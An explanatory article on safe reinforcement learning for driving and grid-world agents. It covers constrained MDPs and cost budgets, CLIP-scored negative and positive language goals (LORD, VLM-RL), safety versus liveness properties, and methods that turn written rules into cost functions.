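# Teaching reinforcement learning agents what to avoid: constraints, negative language goals and collisions

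## Rewards, costs and descriptions of unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. Each time the agent takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a numerical score for that step. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that produces a higher total score. As Bista explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this differs from supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled answers, because nobody shows the agent the correct action.

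A designer usually wants a reinforcement learning agent to complete a task without doing damage. The designer can combine both goals in a single reward, or measure damage separately and limit it. A more recent approach describes the damage in an ordinary sentence and uses a vision model to score how well each camera image matches that description. The differences are easiest to see in the example of a car that must cross a town without hitting anything.

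### The car as a learning problem

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-RL*, built something very close to this case in a simulated town with twenty other vehicles on the road. The *state* is everything about the situation at one instant that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of every vehicle. An agent rarely receives the full state. Theirs received a map-like view from above showing the road, lane markings and traffic, along with the car's own steering, throttle and speed and the next 15 points of its route. This partial view of the state is called an *observation*, though much of the literature uses the two words loosely.

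In Huang and colleagues' set-up, an *action* is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering, from full left to full right, and the other ranges from full brake to full throttle. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent receives into an action. Here it is a neural network, which is adjusted during training. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. Theirs ended when the car hit anything, strayed more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stayed below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. For a car with a single town to cross, arrival also ends the episode, but Huang and colleagues gave the car a new destination and let it drive on.

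The *reward* is the number that arrives at each step. What the agent learns to raise is the *return*, the total of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it is 100 steps away and about 0.13 if it is 200 steps away. Discounting therefore favours reaching rewards sooner, but it also shrinks the penalty for a distant crash, which is less desirable.

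The same policy on the same street will earn different returns on different days, because traffic varies and many policies choose their actions partly at random. The *expected return* is the average over this variation. Rare events usually have little effect on an average, so a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand loses very little expected return unless the penalty for crashing is enormous.

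A *cost* is a number, kept separate from the reward, that marks unsafe steps. For example, it could be 1 on any step with a collision and 0 on every other step. If each trip is an episode that ends at the first collision, the total cost of a trip is either 0 or 1, and its expected value, without discounting, is the probability of a collision on that trip. The *cost budget* is the highest expected total that the designer will accept, so a budget of 0.01 allows a collision on one trip in a hundred on average. Cost can also mark less serious events, such as each step spent too close to a cyclist, in which case the total counts those steps.

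A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is the standard way to model reward and cost together. Its solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a budget. The budget limits the average cost over trips, so a single trip can still exceed it. Bista lists this limit on expected cost as one of several notions of safety. A stricter notion requires that the state never leave a safe set, and another forbids unsafe exploration during learning.

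Learning by trial and error means crashing a great deal, so most researchers do it in simulation, where the program also knows exactly when two bodies touch and can report a collision for free. Four simulators matter most here:

- Highway-env, as Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, describe it, draws vehicles as coloured rectangles on a multi-lane road and lets the agent change lane or speed.
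- CARLA, which Huang and colleagues used, renders whole towns with junctions, traffic lights and moving traffic.
- MetaDrive assembles new road layouts from standard pieces, which makes it convenient for testing a policy on roads it has never driven.
- Safety Gymnasium gives simulated robots navigation and movement tasks and reports cost separately from reward.

### Four ways to ask for the same thing

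The simplest reward is 1 when the car arrives and 0 at every other step. The designer only has to supply a test for success, here a check of the car's position against its destination. This reward discourages collisions only indirectly, because a crashed car never arrives, and a crash earns the same 0 as a wrong turn. The reward is also very sparse, because an untrained car may drive for a long time before it earns the 1. Engineers usually respond by adding hand-written terms. One Highway-env reward that Ye and colleagues used for comparison gives 0.2 for each step survived and up to 0.8 more for speed. Huang and colleagues object that such terms take time and expertise to write and can conflict with one another.

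Adding a penalty for collisions requires a collision detector and a penalty size in the same units as the rest of the reward. Choosing the size is the hard part. Suppose a careful policy never crashes and collects 50 points a trip for its progress, while a hurried one averages 60 points before penalties and crashes on one trip in twenty. With a penalty of 100, the hurried policy nets 60 − 5 = 55 points and scores higher than the careful one. With a penalty of 300, it nets 45 and scores lower. The two policies tie at a penalty of 200, a figure nobody could have worked out beforehand by looking at the road. Bista likewise notes that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if it expects enough reward elsewhere. A large enough penalty would prevent this in the example, but the designer has to know how large, and the answer changes whenever someone adjusts another term in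 the reward.

A limit on expected collisions needs the same detector as a penalty, but the designer sets a tolerable rate instead of a number of points. In the example, a limit of 0.01 rules out the hurried policy, which has a rate of 0.05, however many points it collects. A regulator who has never seen the reward function can also debate whether one collision in a hundred trips is acceptable more easily than whether a penalty of 200 points is large enough. The designer still needs a reward to choose among the policies that meet the limit.

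The last option is to describe a collision in words. Ye and colleagues wrote "a collision is happening" and rewarded the agent for being in situations that did not resemble this description. They reasoned that people and pretrained models can both recognize a collision, whereas "drive safely" covers countless scenes that look nothing alike. A description of a state to avoid is called a *negative language goal*, and a description of a state to reach or maintain is called a *positive language goal*. Huang and colleagues paired the positive goal "the road is clear with no car accidents" with the negative goal "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Such a pair is called a *contrasting language goal*.

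For this option, the designer supplies the wording, a pretrained model that can compare words with images, and a camera view that the model can interpret. The reward itself needs no collision detector, which is much of the option's appeal outside a simulator. The designer does not have to choose a penalty for crashing, but the reward still implies one, because the model's scores for images of a crash and of an empty street determine how much worse the crash is rated.

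### From a sentence to a number

Most of this work uses CLIP, a *vision-language model*, meaning a model trained on images and text together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying text, collected from the internet. One of CLIP's two neural networks takes an image and the other takes a sentence, and each produces a list of numbers of the same length, called a vector. A vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space that images and sentences share.

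Training makes the directions meaningful. Each step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every text, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N false pairs score lower. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every image had one correct text and 32,767 wrong ones. After training, matching images and sentences lie close together. In an example from the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the phrase "a photo of a cat" lies near photographs of cats. CLIP also gives a vector to a sentence that never occurred in the training data, so a designer can write a new description and use it without training CLIP further.

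The score is the *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

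An invented example uses vectors with two entries: (3, 4) for the sentence "a collision is happening", (4, 3) for an image of a crash and (4, −3) for an image of an empty street. All three vectors have length 5.

- Sentence and crash: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Sentence and empty street: (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0

Doubling the crash vector to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, so their dot product equals the cosine.

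Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this score directly as a reward. The sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" was the entire description of one of their tasks, and the simulated robot earned more the better its image fitted the words. Ye and colleagues turned the score round for a state to avoid:

reward = 1 − cos(image, sentence)

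In the toy example, the crash scores 0.04 and the empty street scores 1. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, and the gaps between scores are far smaller. Huang and colleagues subtracted half the negative similarity from half the positive similarity, then rescaled the range from −0.03 to 0 to run from 0 to 1.

A cosine is also not a probability, so a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the image shows a crash. To apply a budget of one collision in a hundred trips, someone would first have to choose a threshold above which an image counts as a collision.

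### Safety, liveness and the parked car

"Cross the town without hitting anything" tells an agent both to reach the other side and to avoid collisions. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished these two kinds of requirement while developing ways to prove that programs running several processes at once behave correctly. He called a requirement that something will not happen a *safety property*, and a requirement that something must happen a *liveness property*. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

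In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define safety and liveness precisely. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the run stops, and a property as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

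"The car never collides" is a safety property, because any violation happens at an identifiable moment and careful driving afterwards cannot undo it. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property if the car can always still reach its destination, since it may then arrive however long it has taken so far. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In one of their examples, an event of one type eventually happens and everything before it is of another type. The car's task has the same form, with arrival as the event and collision-free driving before it.

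They also observed that a safety property can never require that something eventually happens. A parked car can therefore satisfy safety properties without going anywhere. Suppose it is at the kerb with the brake on, touching nothing. Braking keeps it in place, so if it touches nothing at one instant, it touches nothing at the next, provided nobody drives into it, and so it never hits anything. It also never runs a red light, leaves its lane or breaks the speed limit, and a designer can add any number of similar prohibitions without the car breaking one. In *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, the software writer Hillel Wayne makes the general point that a system satisfies all safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing".

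The parked car also does well under three of the four requests. With a collision penalty and no other reward, it scores 0, the highest possible score. Its cost is 0, which is within any budget. Under the negative sentence, it receives close to the maximum reward at every step as long as the street in view stays calm. Only the reward for arrival gives it nothing for standing still. When a trained agent avoids cost by moving little or not at all, the behaviour is called *freezing*.

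Wayne's generalisation needs one qualification, which his own essay supplies. He classes requirements with a time limit as safety properties. "Be across town within thirty minutes" is one, because a car that misses the deadline cannot later undo the failure, and a parked car will miss it. So the argument applies to rules that forbid things the car might do, but not to rules that set a deadline. The 90-second limit that Huang and colleagues placed on near-standstill is such a deadline. Some limit like this is hard to avoid in practice, because training episodes are finite and a car that has not moved by the end of one might still satisfy the liveness property by setting off later.

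## Choosing whether to describe the goal, the hazard or both

A designer who trains an agent with sentences has to decide whether they should describe the goal, the hazard or both. A list of hazards gives a parked car no reason to move, which seems to favor describing the goal. LORD, by Ye and colleagues, nevertheless describes only the hazard.

### The case for describing the hazard

Positive goals work well for some robot tasks. Rocamonde and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot according to how closely its image matched the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". This worked because kneeling robots look more or less alike, so an image that closely matches the phrase probably shows what the designer wanted.

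"Drive safely" can describe very different scenes, such as a car overtaking on an empty motorway or waiting behind a bus. Images of these scenes point in different directions in CLIP's shared space, so no single sentence can lie close to all of them. Collisions vary too, but a single frame can show two vehicles in contact, whereas driving safely is a fact about a whole trip.

Ye and colleagues computed LORD's reward, 1 minus the similarity to the negative goal, from three kinds of observation:

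- **Image.** CLIP compared a picture of the road with the sentence "White car collides with a blue car." Highway-env's coloured rectangles look nothing like photographs, so Ye and colleagues replaced them with realistic cars and removed the background.
- **Video.** S3D, a model trained on clips of people doing everyday tasks, compared the same sentence with the latest 30 frames, or two seconds of driving. Unlike a still image, a video shows how fast the cars are closing on each other.
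- **Text.** A program calculated the time to collision with nearby vehicles and wrote a description such as "No foreseeable collision in 5s." SentenceBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors, compared the description with "a collision is happening".

The text version provides little evidence about whether collisions are easy to picture, because a program calculates from positions and speeds whether a crash is close before SentenceBERT receives the description. All three versions used the model only to compute the reward. The policy received the positions, speeds and headings of the surrounding vehicles as numbers.

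### Seventeen drives in each kind of traffic

Ye and colleagues trained their policies on a four-lane road at a traffic density of 2, in Highway-env's units. They tested the policies on the same kind of road and on five-lane roads at densities of 2.5 and 3. A drive succeeded if the car lasted 30 time steps without a collision, and each policy made 17 drives in each setting.

One baseline, GRAD, used the reward for survival and speed described earlier. Another received only the same small reward at every step. A third, DiLu, had a large language model choose each action. DiLu's success rates of 70%, 65% and 35% are hard to compare with the rest because they cannot come from 17 drives, where the closest possible rate to 70% is 12 out of 17, or 70.6%. Ye and colleagues also trained positive-goal versions of LORD, using "White car drives safely" for images and video and "Ego is driving safely"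 for text, where "ego" means the agent's own car.

The paper reports success as percentages to two decimal places. These are the counts behind them:

| Reward | Training traffic | Density 2.5 | Density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative goal, image | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Negative goal, video | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Negative goal, text | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Positive goal, image | 12 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
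| Positive goal, video | 17 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Positive goal, text | 17 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Constant survival reward | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| GRAD (survival and speed) | 16 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10 of 17 |

The video version of LORD stands out in the densest traffic, with 14 successes against 10 for GRAD and 9 for the constant reward. Seventeen drives leave a lot of room for luck, however. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives these intervals:

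- LORD video, 14 of 17: 59% to 94%
- GRAD, 10 of 17: 36% to 78%
- Constant reward, 9 of 17: 31% to 74%

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. If LORD video and GRAD were equally safe, a gap of four drives or more would still appear about one time in four (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.26). The same test gives p = 0.14 for LORD video against the constant reward. A paired test could be more sensitive if all the policies faced the same 17 traffic patterns, but the difference between LORD video and GRAD would still not be statistically significant. Even if LORD video had succeeded on every pattern where GRAD did and on four more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

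These numbers leave out two further reasons for caution. Video is the best of three LORD versions, and picking the best after seeing the results tends to favor a lucky one. The drives also vary the traffic but not the training. Retraining the same method can produce a noticeably different policy, and the published table gives a single figure per method, with no spread across training runs.

### A bonus for surviving

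LORD's reward would give the agent a reason to avoid crashing even if the model could not tell a crash from an empty road. The reward is 1 minus a cosine, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the reward is never negative. In practice it is well above zero at almost every step, so the agent loses reward when a crash ends the drive early.

A crash can reduce the total reward almost entirely by ending the drive early. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that the similarity to the collision sentence is 0.20 on a clear road and 0.30 in a crash, so the reward is 0.8 or 0.7. Training drives lasted up to 60 steps. Without discounting, a car that stays clear for all 60 steps collects 60 × 0.8 = 48, while one that crashes at step 20 collects 19 × 0.8 + 0.7 = 15.9. Of the 32.1 points the second car loses, 32 come from the 40 steps it never drove and 0.1 comes from the model's lower score for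 the crash.

The constant-reward baseline is, in effect, LORD without the sentence. Its reward per step is smaller, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. This baseline also succeeded on all 17 drives in the training traffic, so LORD's perfect score there is no evidence that the sentence helped. In the densest traffic, LORD had two more successes than the baseline with images, five more with video and one more with text. Ye and colleagues found that LORD's rewards fell as the time to collision shrank, which could help an agent learn to keep its distance, but their driving results are too few to show how much it helped.

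Speed complicates the comparison with GRAD, because a slower car has more time to react, whatever reward it learned from. The agent could drive no slower than 20 metres per second, which covers 600 metres in a 30-second test. In the training traffic, the constant-reward car averaged 610 metres, so it drove almost as slowly as the simulator allowed. The LORD cars averaged between 630 and 694 metres, and GRAD averaged 930. When Ye and colleagues added a speed reward to the text version, it covered 926 metres in the training traffic and succeeded on 16 drives, as many as GRAD. In the densest traffic it succeeded on 11, one more than GRAD.

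The minimum speed also hid the main weakness of a purely negative goal, which is that a car can meet it by standing still. No car in these tests could stop, and success required only 30 steps without a collision, not reaching a destination. In CARLA, where a car can stop, training with LORD's reward alone produced a car that barely moved.

### Was it the hazard that mattered, or the wording?

The comparison between negative and positive goals is more favourable to LORD than the comparison with the baselines. In the densest traffic, the negative goal had 11 successes to the positive goal's 5 with images, 14 to 10 with video and 10 to 4 with text. None of these gaps is conclusive alone (p = 0.08, 0.26 and 0.08), but all three favour the negative goal. Together they come to 35 successes out of 51 against 19 out of 51, a gap that is unlikely to be due to lucky traffic.

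Describing the hazard may not have made the difference, because Ye and colleagues changed the formula along with the sentence. The reward was 1 minus the similarity in the negative version and the similarity itself in the positive version. With similarities between 0.20 and 0.30, the agent receives 0.7 to 0.8 for each step survived in the negative version, but only 0.2 to 0.3 in the positive version. Adding a constant to every reward would be harmless if all drives had the same length, but when a crash cuts a drive short, the constant affects how much survival is worth. In the positive version, the agent can gain up to 0.1 a step by finding scenes with higher similarity scores, which is a large incentive compared with a survival bonus of 0.2.

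The image results would fit this explanation. The positive-goal car crashed on 5 of 17 drives even in its training traffic, yet it scored slightly higher than the negative-goal car on GRAD's reward, which favours speed. Ye and colleagues took this to mean it had learned to accelerate while neglecting collisions, but a smaller reward for staying alive could have produced the same behaviour. They could have distinguished the two explanations by adding a constant to the positive reward so that both versions gave about the same average reward.

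The wording is also a problem because "White car collides with a blue car" is concrete and "White car drives safely" is vague. The experiment therefore compares concrete with vague wording as much as it compares a hazard with a goal. A concrete goal such as "the white car has an empty lane ahead" would have made the comparison fairer.

Positive sentences can also carry a survival bonus. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trained agents on a simulated race track and paid them a small bonus when the camera image resembled a set of positive sentences. Standard methods recorded returns below 2, while several methods with the bonus recorded about 64, which the paper presented as a gain in performance. Most of that gain could be the bonus itself. The paper's formula turns a similarity of 0.27 into (1 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.635, and adding a tenth of that at each of 1,000 steps gives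 63.5, however far the car has travelled. Three months later, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) compared returns without the bonus. None of the policies it tested on the track completed a single stage of the route.

### Using both sentences

Huang and colleagues accepted that collisions are easier to describe than good driving, but objected that a purely negative goal gives the agent too little guidance. Their contrasting language goal has this general form:

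R = α · cos(image, positive) − β · cos(image, negative)

The weights α and β are positive and add up to 1, and a larger β puts more emphasis on avoiding the hazard. Huang and colleagues set both to 0.5, but equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. If the negative similarity varies widely from frame to frame while the positive one hardly changes, the negative sentence will account for most of the differences in reward.

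With equal weights and vectors of length 1, the formula can be rewritten as

R = ½ · image · (positive − negative)

Huang and colleagues' two sentences both mention cars and a road, which appear in nearly every image the simulator produces. Subtracting one sentence from the other removes much of this shared content and leaves what distinguishes a clear road from a crash. LORD uses only one sentence, so it doesn't make this correction.

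Subtracting one similarity from the other can also remove useful information. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma stating that a contrasting goal discriminates between scenes strictly better than a single goal. The lemma covers two images that are equally similar to the positive sentence but differ in their similarity to the negative one. For other pairs, a single goal can discriminate better. An image with a similarity of 0.20 to both sentences gets a contrasting score of 0, and so does one with a similarity of 0.30 to both, although either sentence alone would tell them apart. This happened in the 2024 VLM-RL paper, where similarity to both sentences fell as a car left the road, but the combined score stayed fairly flat.

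To find out whether both sentences were necessary, Huang and colleagues trained versions of VLM-RL with only one of them. They tested each on ten set routes in CARLA, with three training runs per version. These are the averages, with standard deviations across runs:

| Version | Success rate | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative goal only | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.94 ± 0.95 |
| Positive goal only | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 1.47 ± 1.34 |
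| Both goals | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |

Describing both the goal and the hazard did best on each measure. In training, that version also completed 4.4 routes per episode, against about 3 for each single-goal version, and went roughly twice as long between collisions. But three runs are very few. If each run contributed ten drives, success rates of 0.93 and 0.77 correspond to 28 and 23 successes out of 30, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.15). The collision speeds of the single-goal versions varied by about as much as their averages. Huang and colleagues also tested the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate every version's results.

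The near tie between the single-goal versions is more surprising. If hazards were inherently easier for CLIP to recognize, the negative goal should have performed clearly better, as it did in Highway-env. Here the positive sentence was more concrete than "drives safely", and both versions kept the rest of VLM-RL's reward. This suggests that concrete wording may matter more than whether a sentence describes something good or bad, but two averages from three runs each are too little evidence to be sure.

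All three versions also rewarded the car for matching a target speed, staying centred and pointing along the road, so the ablation does not test language by itself. Each version reached 17 to 18 km/h in training, which means the negative-only one did not park as LORD did. The ablation supports adding a positive sentence to a reward that already encourages driving.

The positive sentence could hardly have supplied that reason, because a car parked beside a quiet street fits "the road is clear with no car accidents". *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) repeats the complaint that LORD does nothing to promote good behaviour, but one of its own positive sentences is "no collisions occur", which a parked car also satisfies. Both positive goals describe safety properties in the sense used earlier, and a positive goal helps with liveness only if the agent must act to achieve it.

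### Hazards that neither sentence mentions

The original VLM-RL tests contained no pedestrians or cyclists. *DriveVLM-RL* retrained VLM-RL in a town that also had 20 pedestrians, 20 bicycles and 20 motorcycles, and its success rate was 0.40. The new road users do not explain the whole drop, because VLM-RL averaged 0.77 with the other vehicles removed, compared with 1.0 on empty roads in the original paper.

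A second experiment shows more directly that VLM-RL's sentence about two cars colliding covered little else. Huang and colleagues removed all collision penalties and let an episode continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Of the three methods they compared, VLM-RL had the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles. But it also hit the most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists during training, an average of 608, compared with 556 for a hand-written reward that favoured smooth driving.

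DriveVLM-RL keeps the fixed pair and adds a larger vision-language model to describe any danger in view, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". It averaged 476 such collisions across three runs, though with a standard deviation of 176. DriveMind also generates new sentences, rewriting both the positive and the negative goal when the scene changes enough, and again weights them equally. Both approaches lengthen the list of hazards without requiring the designer to write it all in advance, but the designer then depends on a second model to detect the hazard and describe it correctly.

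The two sentences can also be used separately rather than combined in one score. In their September paper, Tetteh and Fleming added a bonus to the reward based on positive sentences and used negative ones to adjust how heavily the learner penalized cost. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the budget. In MetaDrive's hardest setting, 19.4% of episodes were catastrophes, compared with 31.6% for a standard constrained learner. In the easiest setting, the rate was higher than the standard learner's, at 32.7% compared with 14.0%, and in the middle setting the two rates were nearly the same. The negative sentences had a negligible effect on the penalty, so these results mostly reflect the positive bonus and provide little evidence about the value of describing the hazard.

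### Matching the description to the task

A positive goal makes most sense when success looks recognizable and the agent must work to produce it. Kneeling and "Put carrot in bowl", an example Huang and colleagues take from robot manipulation, both qualify. Arriving across town does not, because the destination may look like any other street. The car's position is a much better test of arrival than any written description, and a designer who has that position can leave out the positive goal or use it for something else.

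A negative goal suits a task in which a few kinds of damage are easy to see and something else already encourages progress, such as a reward for distance covered, a destination check or, as in Highway-env, a simulator in which the car cannot stop. The designer has to name each important hazard, since a sentence about avoiding cars does little to protect cyclists. A negative goal is also worth comparing with a constant survival reward, which uses no sentence and takes almost no computation. LORD's results beat that reward by only a few drives.

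Describing both the goal and the hazard has given the best result so far in simulated driving, though the evidence is three training runs in one town. The case for using both is strongest when the two sentences describe the same kind of scene and differ mainly in the hazard, because the content they share then largely cancels out. The designer also has to check two sentences instead of one, including on scenes such as a car leaving the road, where the two scores can move together and hide the problem.

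## Turning a written rule into a cost

A single image cannot show whether an agent has broken the rule "do not touch lava more than twice". The agent looks the same on its third touch, which breaks the rule, as on its second, which doesn't, so CLIP would give both images the same score. To learn from this rule, the agent needs a cost that also depends on its earlier steps.

Early work produced that cost by training a neural network to interpret the rule. Later methods compared the rule with a written description of each step, or with the whole *trajectory* (the sequence of observations and actions so far). More recently, researchers have asked language models to write the cost function itself.

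### Three kinds of rule

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built a benchmark called HAZARD-WORLD around three kinds of rule. These examples come from its dataset:

- A *budgetary* rule limits how often something may happen: "The water should only be stepped on a max of 5 times."
- A *sequential* rule forbids something after an earlier event: "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."
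- A *relational* rule sets a distance to keep: "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them."

A program can use the agent's current position to check the distance. It also needs a running count to check the limit on water, and a record of whether the agent has walked on grass to check the rule about grass. The cost in a CMDP normally depends only on the current state and action, so the designer has to add the count or the record to the state.

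Writing such rules by hand takes some care. For "do not visit the lava before visiting the water", let lava(t) be 1 if the agent is on lava at step t, and let dry(t) be 1 if it has not yet visited water. Both are 0 otherwise. The rule is then

Σₜ lava(t) · dry(t) = 0

Most people who want to restrict a household robot will not write a cost function, so Yang and colleagues set out to train an agent on the written rule instead.

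Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, phrased the rules. Each worker saw a picture of the environment, the name of a dangerous material and a detail such as the number of visits allowed, and explained the danger as if to a friend. After a student removed the unusable answers, 984 rules remained for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. The whole collection cost about $1,500.

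The grid has 13 × 13 cells, and the agent sees the 7 × 7 cells around it. It collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps onto the material named in the rule. The robot earns 4 points for reaching a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for bumping into the kind of obstacle its rule forbids.

### A map of forbidden cells and an allowance

Yang and colleagues split the agent into an interpreter, which processes the rule, and a policy, which acts on the result. In the grid, the interpreter outputs a *mask* and an allowance. The mask is a 7 × 7 map with a 1 in every visible cell that holds the forbidden material and a 0 elsewhere. The allowance is the number of visits the rule permits. For "do not touch lava more than twice", a correct interpreter marks the lava cells and outputs 2. For a sequential rule, the interpreter also keeps a memory of past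 observations, so the forbidden material appears on the mask only after the triggering event.

The interpreter learns from labelled examples. An agent moving at random first collected about 5,000 trajectories of up to 200 steps, and the benchmark's own cost function supplied the correct mask and allowance. For each cell, the training loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the correct label and p is the interpreter's probability that the cell is forbidden. If a cell does hold lava, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss for the allowance is the squared difference between the predicted and correct numbers.

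The policy starts learning only then, with the interpreter's predictions as its costs. Along with the view of the grid, the policy receives the mask, the allowance and a second mask that shows how far the running count is above or below the allowance. Yang and colleagues found that training the interpreter and the policy at the same time was risky, because the policy adapted to masks that were still wrong.

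The training set paired 787 of the grid rules with 10,000 maps. The tests used the other 197 rules and also changed the rewards. One baseline fed the text and the view into a single network, without a mask or an allowance, and used the same constrained learner. A second trained that network for reward alone, and a third moved at random.

Yang and colleagues reported up to 11 times the reward of the baselines and up to 1.8 times fewer violations, without error bars. The single network often failed to learn the new task, which makes a large reward multiple easier to reach. They also tested the policy with correct masks and allowances to find out which inputs mattered. Removing the mask increased violations in excess of the allowance by 67%, but the full agent had almost none, so the absolute increase was small.

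The method's main limitation is that someone must write the true cost function before the interpreter can learn. Once trained, the interpreter can handle new wordings of familiar rules, but a new kind of hazard requires new labels.

### Comparing the rule with a description of each step

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, tried to remove the true cost function from training. They used GPT-3.5 to shorten a wordy rule to its essential prohibition. Meanwhile, a program filled in templates to describe what the agent had just done. A smaller language model from the BERT family turned the shortened rule and the description into vectors, and the cost followed from their cosine similarity:

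cost = 1 if cos(rule, description) > T, otherwise 0

Lou and colleagues set the threshold T to 0.4 in a version of HAZARD-WORLD's grid and to 0.55 in a robot task from Safety Gymnasium. Each task came with 20 rules, each naming a hazard to avoid.

They also trained the BERT model briefly on pairs of rules, with this loss for each pair:

½ (Y − cos(rule 1, rule 2))²

Y is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 otherwise. Two differently worded rules that forbid lava, with a similarity of 0.7, give a loss of 0.045, and training pushes their vectors closer together. Training took only ten rounds of 128 pairs and raised recall, the share of true violations that the method caught, from 86.6% to 98.0%. Precision, the share of the violations it reported that were real, rose from 87.4% to 89.8%.

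Shortening the rules also helped. On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, the agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode with rules shortened by GPT-3.5, compared with 6.8 with the original wording. Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each described step broke the rule. GPT-4 missed few violations but produced a worse policy than the similarity method, and GPT-3.5 did worst. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so this ranking is mainly of historical interest.

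In some tasks, the agent trained on predicted costs broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made it more cautious, for example by discouraging it from walking beside a hazard. This caution may help at first, but false alarms make up a growing share of the cost as the agent improves. Suppose a detector catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe steps. If 10% of steps are violations, about 92% of its alarms are correct. Once training has cut violations to 0.5% of steps, only about 33% of its alarms are correct, so most of the remaining cost is for harmless behaviour.

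The method still requires much of the expert work of writing a cost function. The program that describes each step already has to detect that the agent is standing on lava, which is most of what a cost function for lava does. Lou and colleagues mainly solved how to connect many possible wordings of a rule to that description.

A high similarity also shows only that two texts are about the same thing. "The agent stepped off the lava" may be very close to "avoid lava". Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, found similarity alone insufficient and added a yes-or-no check by a language model such as Llama 3. They multiplied the similarity by 1 for a violation and by 0 otherwise, so a harmless step has zero cost however closely its description resembles the rule. This requires a language-model query for every agent at every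 step.

### Matching a rule to a whole trajectory

A description of one step cannot show that the agent is on lava for the third time. In *From Text to Trajectory* (2024), Dong, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared the rule with everything the agent had done so far. Their method, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), handles counts, sequences and distances, as well as rules that require arithmetic, such as one that gives the agent 20 health points and deducts 3 for lava and 2 for grass.

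TTCT adapts CLIP's approach, with trajectories in place of images. One network turns the trajectory into a vector and another does the same for the rule, and a high similarity means that the trajectory breaks the rule. The training data are trajectories from a random policy, which a program matched to the rules they broke using templates. Training combines three losses:

- The matching loss raises the similarity between each trajectory and the rules it breaks, and lowers the rest. CLIP assumes one correct text per image, but a single trajectory can break several rules at once, so TTCT allows for several correct matches.
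- The timing loss compares the rule with every step of the trajectory. It raises the similarity at the step where the violation happens and lowers it at all earlier steps.
- The blame loss trains TTCT to divide a total cost among the steps before the violation.

The blame loss is needed because a cost that arrives only at the end tells the agent little about its mistake. If the rule is "after you touch lava, don't step on grass", the agent incurs a cost on the grass, although touching the lava was what made the grass forbidden. For a violation at step T, the blame loss is

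(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_{T−1} − C)²

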